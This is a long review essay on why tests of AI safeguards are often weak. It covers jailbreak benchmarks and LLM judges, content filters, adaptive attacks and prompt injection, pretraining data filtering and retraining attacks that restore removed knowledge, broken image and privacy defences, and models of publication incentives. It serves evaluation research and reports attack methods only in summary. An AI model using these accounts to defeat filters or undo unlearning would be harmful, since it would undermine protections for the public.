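The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in March 2025) describes three weaknesses in safety tests of language models, one of which is the judges. It mostly discusses jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do something it was trained to refuse, but tests of filters use many of the same datasets and judges.

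The first weakness is that the test sets are small. Common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 58%. Two defences whose scores differ by ten points on such a test may be equally good.

Methods also vary in ways that readers may not notice. Beyer and colleagues ran one published attack against the same Llama model under several settings a careful researcher might choose, such as the format of the conversation and the precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the standard system message, the general instructions that come before a user's prompt. A new defence could therefore seem to beat an older one because its designers formatted the prompts differently.

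The team compared two popular judges on about 5.27 million answers. The success rates measured with each differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varied from one model to another, the choice of judge can change which model looks safest.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of a comparison that OpenAI published between its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated from a chart that an automated judge found o1 had resisted 274 of 313 jailbreak attempts and Claude 247, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because larger internal tests supported it, but outside researchers usually have only the public datasets.

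They also acknowledge that small tests need few resources and can reveal large effects. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a supposedly secure defence fails most of the time, but too few to rank two defences with similar scores, which researchers try to do in many results tables. The paper's case studies show how these errors arise, but not how many published conclusions are wrong.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

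Filters can do well against published attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten jailbreak methods against systems that filter both prompts and answers. They used 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

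The criticism is fair, but a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack it will face. One attack on Llama 2 got past OpenAI's moderation filter on 57% of prompts, Llama Guard on 35% and a third filter on 2%. Many of these prompts did not produce harmful answers, since the attack drew one from the unfiltered model only 17% of the time. These were also static tests of the filters, because the attacks were designed to defeat only the models.

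A filter can also remain effective when the attack keeps searching. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model. A filter based on an eight-billion-parameter model cut the rate to 3%, while most of the other safeguards made no clear difference.

Safety filters can score much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the scores of about ten filters on public prompts and newly written ones.

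Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on the public set, correctly classified 91.0% of the 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Chance alone can't explain such a large drop, even with so few new prompts. The filter may have learned the public benchmarks, or the drop may partly reflect the style of the new prompts, which hid their harmful purpose behind a professional setting.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though the attack success rates first reported for most of them were near zero.

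### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material is harder to misuse. They used the biology knowledge covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark common in unlearning research, as a fairly harmless stand-in for such material. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from related scientific papers, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. Their stronger filter removed all such documents, about 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set used in the final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restored some of them.

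The list of terms was deliberately broad. In one check on labelled documents, it caught 98% of those containing the unwanted knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to keep more of the harmless text by removing individual tokens (words or word pieces) instead of whole documents.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the filtered models on the same amount of text without the removed documents. The filtered models are therefore close to the model that strict unlearning is meant to approximate, one retrained without the unwanted data.

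O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance. Some of the accuracy that other researchers measured before unlearning may therefore have come from test-taking tricks. The team set aside 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the strongly filtered one about 35%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored 36% and 24%. With filtering, the score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by less than two points.

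The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It had no such effect on the filtered models.

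*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins.

### What data filtering does not prevent

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models could answer questions about the dangerous topic when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and an abstract together. A model connected to a search engine could find such material itself.

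Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. In a further experiment on smaller models from another team, removing toxic and harmful text gave little extra protection against retraining and made the models easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a scientific fact but can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere.

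They also report that adding false biology to the training data, in the hope of making the model harder to retrain, brought no convincing improvement and sometimes raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. They warn that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

### Longer tests and their cost

The paper lists ten earlier studies that tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge by retraining. Their longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and half stopped before 400. A safeguard that fails at step 1,000 would have passed many of those tests, so longer runs are a clear improvement. But O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many, because anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

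The length of a test also means little without a clear endpoint. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then retrained them on medical papers. The largest filtered model needed only about 0.1 million tokens to predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That is far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of success. A model may get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary before it can answer many more medical questions.

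At regular intervals during the original training, Glarou and Jaggi also trained models to predict some of the removed medical text badly. This raised the retraining needed to about 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. These figures come from the method's own designers.

Few university groups could afford to repeat *Deep Ignorance* from scratch. The training runs took place under a $476,000 computing contract, and each model needed about 15,600 hours of processor time on specialised chips. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

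The long retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Even if that is the time for only one of the four runs in each test, all four would take less than 1% of the chip hours needed to train the model. Researchers who propose an unlearning method usually start with a model that someone else has trained, so they could adopt the longer test without training a model themselves. O'Brien and colleagues also released their models and code, which lets other teams attack the filtered models directly.

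## The same pattern in older research on adversarial examples and privacy

Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial examples also made a series of strong claims that later failed, starting several years before most safeguards for generative models existed. So did researchers who try to stop models from revealing their training data. If weak tests recur across such different problems, the cause is unlikely to be specific to unlearning or concept erasure. It could be the publishing incentives these fields share, but it could also be that such tests are hard to do well.

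### Nine defences in 2018

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. To a person, the altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat. In symbols, the attacker starts with a picture x whose correct label is y and looks for a picture x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where f is the classifier and ε is the largest change allowed. On CIFAR-10, the old collection of tiny pictures that backdoor researchers also use, a common limit is 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value. This problem is much better defined than "harmful content", because everyone can agree on what the attacker may do and when an attack has worked. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

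In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR conference. All nine papers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences protected against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, which hides the information that standard attacks use but leaves the weakness in place. The team defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each paper. They released their results in February, more than two months before the conference.

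The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. The best-known version looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part finds the alteration δ that most increases the error ℓ, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error on average. A classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% right without an attack, so adversarial training was a real but partial success.

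### Advice that became a checklist

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. One is that attackers who can only send queries do better than attackers with full access, who should have the advantage. The team said that the signs might not catch every case. Yet Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs.

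In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model and adaptive attacks, and they also provide a much longer checklist, whose first item is not to follow it mindlessly. They warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They also say that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. The same objection applies to erasure papers that run the two familiar prompt attacks from 2024 on every new method.

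Under the guidelines, authors should release their code and trained models, partly so that re-testing takes less work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them.

### Adaptive attacks that weren't strong enough

Researchers took much of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team re-tested 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, whose designers had almost all used adaptive attacks in their own tests, and defeated every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. The designers of 12 confirmed the results, and those of the other did not reply.

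Tramèr and colleagues chose these 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported on all 13, so they didn't pick out only the failures.

The designers of one of the 13 defenses "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. In this defense, a classifier proposes a label for a picture, and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' adaptive attack tried to fool the classifier and then to raise the scores of the detectors for wrong classes. But only the detector for the proposed label matters, so the attack wasted some of its small allowance of changes on detectors that did not affect the result. An attack with a better-chosen goal reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

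An incomplete test like this can mislead readers more than a missing one. Reviewers can easily see that a paper has no adaptive attack, but they can't tell that an adaptive attack has the wrong goal without working out what a better attack would do, which is most of the work of a re-test.

Other tests among the 13 failed for simpler reasons. Some designers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. In one case, they ran the attack for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues did better with existing techniques, and concluded that the problem was how people tested, not the tools available.

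Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to check the attack that a defence's designers used to test it. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer, so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the permitted limit. They then run the designers' attack on this altered network. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example there, its failure against the original network gives little reason to believe that the defence is robust.

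Zimmermann and colleagues tried this check on 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. One attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because of a mistake in the designers' code. Nobody had yet broken that defence, but its robust accuracy fell from about 60% to 1% or less after Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the mistake and ran the attack for longer. The check also passed two flawed tests, including one where the designers had given a sound attack the wrong labels. The results show that the check can catch bad tests, but they don't show how common bad tests are, because other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences.

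Automated tests are another remedy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A package like this exposes careless tests with little effort. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that, whatever the attack, designers can always build a weak defence that stops it.

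One recent defence pairs each class with a dummy class, steers altered pictures into the dummy, and then translates the dummy back into the correct label. AutoAttack tries only to push a picture out of its correct class, so the picture often lands in the dummy class and the defence still labels it correctly. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids both classes, which halved the measured robustness.

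| Defence | Robust accuracy, original or standard test | Robust accuracy, improved attack | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited to the strongest units, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Detectors alone, without the classifier | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Training guided by a teacher model | 60% | 1% or less | Zimmermann and colleagues |
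| Dummy classes | 59% | 30% | Yu and colleagues |

The third and fifth defences in the table kept more than half of their reported robustness, so a method can still have value even if the test of it was flawed. Adversarial training works better without the first defence.

Adversarial training has held up as a defense since 2018, and other defenses now come with proofs of robustness. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that adversarial training is hard to apply to large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures, and that the proofs typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

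### Three faults in tests of privacy

A model trained on patients' records may reveal who the patients are, even if it never reproduces a record. Researchers test for this with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Four came from peer-reviewed papers on privacy. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a general training technique that some people expect to protect privacy. The main score is the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the records not used in training.

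The first fault is averaging over all the records. Aerni and colleagues imagine a defence that reveals whether one person's record was in the training data and nothing else. For a dataset of 50,000 records, this raises the attacker's score by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points, so the system looks almost perfectly private even though it doesn't protect that person at all.

This problem is milder in real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training pictures, to measure the risk for each picture separately. The ordinary score was 4%, but an attacker could identify the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The exposed pictures tended to be odd, such as a boat on land or people labeled "truck".

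Few teams can train 20,000 models for every defence, so Aerni and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. They planted 500 unusual pictures, many with wrong labels, in the training data and measured how often an attacker could identify them. For ordinary training, the score for the planted pictures closely matched that of the most exposed natural picture, which suggests that they did not exaggerate the danger in that case.

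The second fault, also a familiar one, is testing defences against weak or non-adaptive attacks. A defence called HAMP scrambles the model's confidence in its answers but does not change the answers. A standard attack that relies on confidence identified only 2.1% of training records, while a simple attack that uses only the answers identified almost three times as many.

The third fault is comparing a defence with a weak baseline. The usual baseline is DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. Its guarantee is stated in terms of ε, the same measure of privacy that appears in the strict definition of unlearning. This ε is unrelated to the one that limits changes to a picture. A strong guarantee greatly reduces accuracy, and none of the five defences had been compared with a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Since the defences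 offer no guarantee, Aerni and colleagues gave up DP-SGD's guarantee too and tuned the method for accuracy. Their most accurate version, at 91%, leaked at least 5.5 times less than any of the defences with similar accuracy.

Correcting the first two faults raised the measured leakage by a factor of 2 to more than 50, depending on the defence, and changed how the defences ranked. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private of the five. It came second to last in the new test, where an attacker identified 72% of the planted records.

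Two of the defences reached 92% to 93% accuracy, slightly higher than the best DP-SGD version. DP-SGD also protected privacy poorly when the team raised its accuracy to about 92%, so perhaps no method can protect the most exposed records at that level of accuracy. All these results come from one dataset.

Newer privacy research has similar problems. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studied attacks that reconstruct the faces of people in the training data. Changing only the attack's mathematical goal and the size of its steps multiplied the success rate on one dataset by between 1.16 and 6.59. Against a defence called NegLS, the rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

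The same changes also raised the success rate against an undefended model, from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS still gives some protection, but its advantage over no defence shrank from about 72 percentage points to 28. Smith and colleagues also found that the choice of face-recognition program can affect the result. For one model, a standard program recognised the right person in 43% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one did so in 90% of the same reconstructions.

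### The case that the problems got harder

Some of these failures may come more from the difficulty of the work than from any wish to publish quickly. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026), argues that researchers who couldn't solve the simple problem of small changes to images have moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

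With language models, researchers have no exact definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on the attacker, who may send any prompt and sometimes retrain the model. The boundaries of the training data are also unclear, since a model may learn the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without being trained on the books.

The problems are harder to solve partly because text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change a prompt by tiny amounts, as they can a picture. Automated searches therefore work less well, and people still find many of the best attacks by hand. Nobody has a reliable way to find the worst prompts, so designers of a defence can't run one strong automated attack and trust the result, or train the model against those prompts.

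Evaluation now depends on judges that make mistakes and on measures of usefulness for a system that people use for almost anything. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may test a different model.

Rando and colleagues divide these problems into seven difficulties and check six research areas for them. Unlearning is one of only two areas with all seven. Researchers have moved beyond the exact retraining standard and now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the overlapping biology. They often promise protection even against people who can change the model's weights.

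Rando and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones, so greater difficulty is a sign of maturity. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can define it precisely. But they think scientific progress needs narrower, measurable problems, and they want researchers to state in each paper which of the two aims they are pursuing.

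Others argue that language models make the task easier, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb in any context, whereas a classifier has to get every picture right. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent questions.

Others argue that companies can make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with filters and other protections. Rando and colleagues grant that this protects users but object that outsiders cannot properly test complex, secret systems. Still others argue that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case and doubt that current tests can measure it.

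Difficulty is a plausible explanation for the failure of the defence with a detector for each class, where careful designers made a subtle mistake. It is less plausible where a trivial change exposed the problem, as when unlearned models failed on two questions in one prompt. Vague goals can't explain the failures in image classification, because researchers there had an exact definition of success and still published tests that were far too weak.

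### When reviewers suspect every defence

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make nearly the opposite complaint about publishing. They say that so many defences have been broken that reviewers are now suspicious of all of them. Reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that a defence was tested too little, and the review period is too short for its authors to run enough extra experiments. The paper is rejected, and researchers lose the motivation to improve defences. Even if a defence is accepted, a team of specialists may later break it, which makes reviewers more suspicious.

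Eykholt and colleagues think that papers on attacks are judged leniently by comparison. Their example is a 2023 paper on hiding improper access to hospital records from a detection program. The attacker is a staff member who is assumed to have full access to the program. They calculate that even an attacker with partial knowledge of a week's log would need to know 30% of it, or nearly 25,000 entries, whereas a doctor working every day would see only about 140 patients that week. They would prefer to judge a model as part of a larger system, in which a company could notice and block someone who sends thousands of strange queries.

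The argument about threat models is strong, and it resembles the case for testing a school's drawing app with ordinary prompts. The claim about reviewers has less support, because Eykholt and colleagues don't count rejected papers or quote any reviews, and all 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study passed peer review despite inadequate tests.

Both complaints could still be true. Reviewers who can't tell a strong adaptive attack from a weak one will accept some bad defences and reject some good ones. The planted weakness that Zimmermann and colleagues propose could help with both mistakes. Honest authors could use it to answer a vague suspicion, and reviewers could use it to give a specific reason for rejecting a paper.

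### Difficulty, incentives or both

Judging by research on adversarial examples and privacy, weak tests of safeguards are unlikely to go away as the field matures. Asking for adaptive attacks probably isn't enough to fix the problem, since image researchers adopted them within about three years and still often got the wrong answer.

The case that incentives cause this pattern is weaker. Image classification, privacy and generative model safety have similar conferences and rewards, but in all three it is also hard to show that no attack works. Honest mistakes in an attack tend to make the method being tested look better than it is, even if the researchers have nothing to gain.

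Weak baselines are better evidence of incentives, because researchers control how well they run the methods they compare against. Aerni and colleagues report that designers typically compare a new defence with a weak version of DP-SGD. But even this has an innocent explanation. People normally use DP-SGD for its privacy guarantee, so it was natural to compare with a version that had one.

The rapid spread of adaptive attacks also fits both accounts. Researchers may have learned from earlier failures, or they may have realised reviewers now expected such a test and done just enough to satisfy them. A paper that reuses an old attack looks much the same either way.

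The critics are not fully independent of one another. Nicholas Carlini or Florian Tramèr co-wrote six of the works described here, including the 2019 guidelines and the argument about difficulty, and both worked on three of the six. This overlap is a greater concern for the explanations, which rest partly on the judgement of a small group, than for the broken defences, where other people can check the attacks and most of the designers accepted the results.

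Separating the two causes would require comparing researchers who work on the same problem under different rewards. For example, a company's internal team might test a safeguard before release and earn as much credit for breaking it as for approving it. If that team made the same mistakes as academic authors, the difficulty of the problem would be the better explanation. Neither of the older fields has such a comparison.

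## Why careful testing can lose: models of research incentives

Without such a comparison, researchers can still use models, which here means simplified accounts of how people respond to rewards. A model can show whether publication incentives would be enough to produce weak tests even if everyone were honest.

### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters of this expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

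The critics are right if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same time. Let t₁ be the effort a teacher puts into tested skills and t₂ the effort put into everything else. The teacher chooses both to maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort and C is the personal cost of the total. Because the cost depends only on the total, a teacher who moves an hour from t₂ to t₁ works no harder and gains a₁ − a₂. If the school can't measure the second kind of teaching, a₂ is zero, and any reward for test scores draws all the effort to the test.

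Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and not reward the measured task. This result relies on their assumption that people will do some work without extra pay. The conclusion also changes if effort on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then encourages both.

In research on safeguards, employers can easily count accepted papers but struggle to judge how well researchers tested their methods. By this reasoning, rewards for papers will draw time away from testing unless better tests also lead to more accepted papers. Whether they do depends on how long the tests take, how many methods pass and what happens to those that fail.

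### A year in an invented lab

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 48 working weeks a year and needs 10 weeks to build each new safeguard. It can then spend 2 weeks on static tests or 6 weeks on adaptive ones.

With static tests, each project takes 12 weeks, so the lab finishes four a year. All four look successful, and if conferences accept 25% of such papers, the lab publishes an average of one a year. With adaptive tests, each project takes 16 weeks, so the lab finishes three. If only 20% of its safeguards survive and it submits only those, it submits an average of 0.6 papers a year. Even if conferences accepted all of them, the lab would publish less than it does with static tests.

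The careful lab does better if it can also publish its failures. If conferences accept 50% of its papers on safeguards that survive testing and 25% of its papers on the 2.4 that fail, the lab publishes 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 papers.

| Testing strategy | Projects a year | Papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Static tests, 2 weeks | 4 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive tests, 6 weeks, only survivors submitted, all accepted | 3 | 0.6 |
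| Adaptive tests, 6 weeks, survivors accepted at 50% and failures at 25% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive tests, 2 weeks, only survivors submitted, all accepted | 4 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive tests, 2 weeks, survivors accepted at 50% and failures at 25% | 4 | 1.2 |

In the last two rows, a shared tool has made adaptive tests as quick as static ones. Careful testing still loses if the lab can publish only its successes, because the lab now knows that most of its methods don't work. If the lab can also publish failures, careful testing wins once the tests take less than about 4.4 weeks.

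The result also depends on what share of safeguards survive testing. If two-thirds of the lab's safeguards survived the six-week tests and conferences accepted half of those papers, the lab would get 1.0 paper even without publishing any failures. The same rewards therefore discourage careful testing most in areas where methods usually fail.

The lab gains nothing by cheating. If it ran the adaptive tests, hid the bad results and submitted all three projects as successes, it would get 0.75 papers at the 25% rate. It would do better by skipping the tests, which would also leave it with no bad results to hide.

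A penalty for later refutation could change the result. Suppose reviewers can't tell which safeguards are sound, so 0.8 of the static lab's 1.0 papers describe a method that an adaptive attack would break. If each flawed paper has a 10% chance of being refuted, the lab's expected loss is 0.08 times the penalty. When the careful lab can publish its failures, it gets 0.9 papers and does better than the static lab if the penalty exceeds 1.25 papers' worth of credit. When it can publish only its successes, at the 50% rate, it gets 0.3 papers, and the penalty would have to exceed 8.75 papers. If the chance of refutation were 50%, a penalty above 1.75 papers would be enough even in this second case.

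Penalties of that size seem unlikely at present. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that the conferences have no official process for correcting errors in accepted papers and no clear place for refutations. A refutation may also come after a student author has graduated and found a job.

### Why failures go unpublished

The 25% acceptance rate for failures is probably higher than the real rate. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects figures from other fields. In one comparison, 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt. In another study, of a group of experiments funded by the US National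 Science Foundation, about two-thirds of the null results were never written up, so much of the loss happened before peer review.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) provide the closest evidence from machine learning in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method for solving equations related to fluid flow. Machine learning was faster in 76 of the papers and slower in four, with similar or mixed results in two. But 60 of the 76 papers that found machine learning faster had used a weak baseline. Some, for instance, compared a quick, rough solution from machine learning with a slow, highly accurate one from the standard method, which could also have run faster at lower accuracy.

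McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the ten aren't a representative sample. Speed and accuracy are much easier to define than harmful content, so vague goals can't explain these results. Limited expertise might explain them, since machine learning researchers may not know which numerical method is best for an equation.

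Authors have several reasons to abandon a negative result. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists the risk of rejection, the time needed for the write-up and the few citations it is likely to attract. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) adds that students may hold back such results if they expect reviewers to reject any paper without a top score. It also points out that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. If each failure in the worked example took two more weeks to document, the careful lab's output would fall from 0.9 papers to about 0.8.

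Reviewers also have good reasons to be selective. A new safeguard may fail because the idea is wrong or because the lab built it badly, and a failed method that nobody else was planning to use may teach readers little. Lee, who wants journals to publish more failures, warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes the bias in machine learning to both authors and publishers and says it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

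### How weak methods spread without a decision

The invented lab could compare its options and choose the more profitable one. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that weak methods can spread even if nobody makes such a choice. They simulated 100 labs whose members never cheat. The labs test hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and can always publish a new positive result but never a new negative one.

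Each lab has a power W, the chance that it detects a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Effort stands for everything that makes research more rigorous. It slows the lab down, so the chance that a lab starts a study in a given time step is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

It also protects against false positives, which occur at the rate

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

After each step, the simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more, and the one that has earned the most from publishing becomes the parent of a new lab. The new lab copies its parent's methods, sometimes with a small random change. This represents successful researchers whose students go on to found labs of their own.

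The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. By the formulas, such a lab publishes about 0.08 papers per step, of which 36% are false. A lab with the same power and the minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%. It publishes 0.68 papers per step, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false. Labs whose effort randomly drops a little are therefore slightly more successful, so others copy them and effort falls across the population. A researcher in the last generation might sincerely believe that their methods are sound.

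Smaldino and McElreath then added replications of published studies to their model. They made replications easy to publish and set the penalty for a result that failed to replicate at 100 times the value of the original paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs in a simpler version without copying. With enough replication, careful labs earned more on average, but the highest earners were careless labs that were lucky enough to escape refutation. A system that gives jobs and students mainly to the top performers will therefore keep selecting careless labs. The penalty in the worked example has the same problem, because it equalised only the average results of the two strategies. If only the most productive few get jobs, a penalty that makes careless labs earn less on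 average may not be enough.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) checked the simulation by rewriting it from the published description. The programmer worked without help from Smaldino and McElreath, who joined the project later. The main result held, but the rewrite exposed a coding error that had stopped labs from using their own replication rates. In the corrected version, labs at first turned almost entirely to replication, because replications were certain to be published. They put less and less effort into this work, and once effort was low enough, careless new research became more rewarding and replication declined again. Credit for re-tests could similarly encourage careless ones if nobody checks their quality.

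A related model by Higginson and Munafò suggests that researchers who want successful careers should mostly run small studies of new ideas, with statistical power of only 10% to 40%. About half of the papers they published would reach wrong conclusions, according to the passage quoted in *Reproducibility of science*, a review of fraud and carelessness in research.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24% and did not improve over time, although statisticians had been urging researchers to use larger samples since 1962. The model predicts this pattern, but habit or a shortage of money for larger studies could also have kept power low.

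In research on image classifiers, adaptive attacks went from rare to nearly universal within about three years, but this didn't solve the problem. One version of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation may explain why. They held statistical power constant, on the grounds that institutions can measure at least part of it and require a minimum. The simulated labs then spent less effort on avoiding false positives, which is much harder for reviewers to check. The quality of an adaptive attack is similarly hard for reviewers to check.

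Smaldino and McElreath believe their conclusion holds if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output. Both conditions seem plausible for research on safeguards. But they did not test the model across a full range of settings, and a safeguard can work partially, unlike a hypothesis that is simply true or false. A safeguard that stops casual users but fails against experts may still be worth publishing.

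### When reviewers take shortcuts too

So far, the chance of acceptance has been fixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets reviewers change their behaviour. The paper is mainly about a conference full of AI-written papers and reviews, but people can follow every strategy in its model too.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on quick-to-check signs of quality such as good presentation or a familiar set of experiments. When more authors aim for acceptance, reviewers have more work and more reason to take shortcuts, which in turn gives authors more reason to aim for acceptance.

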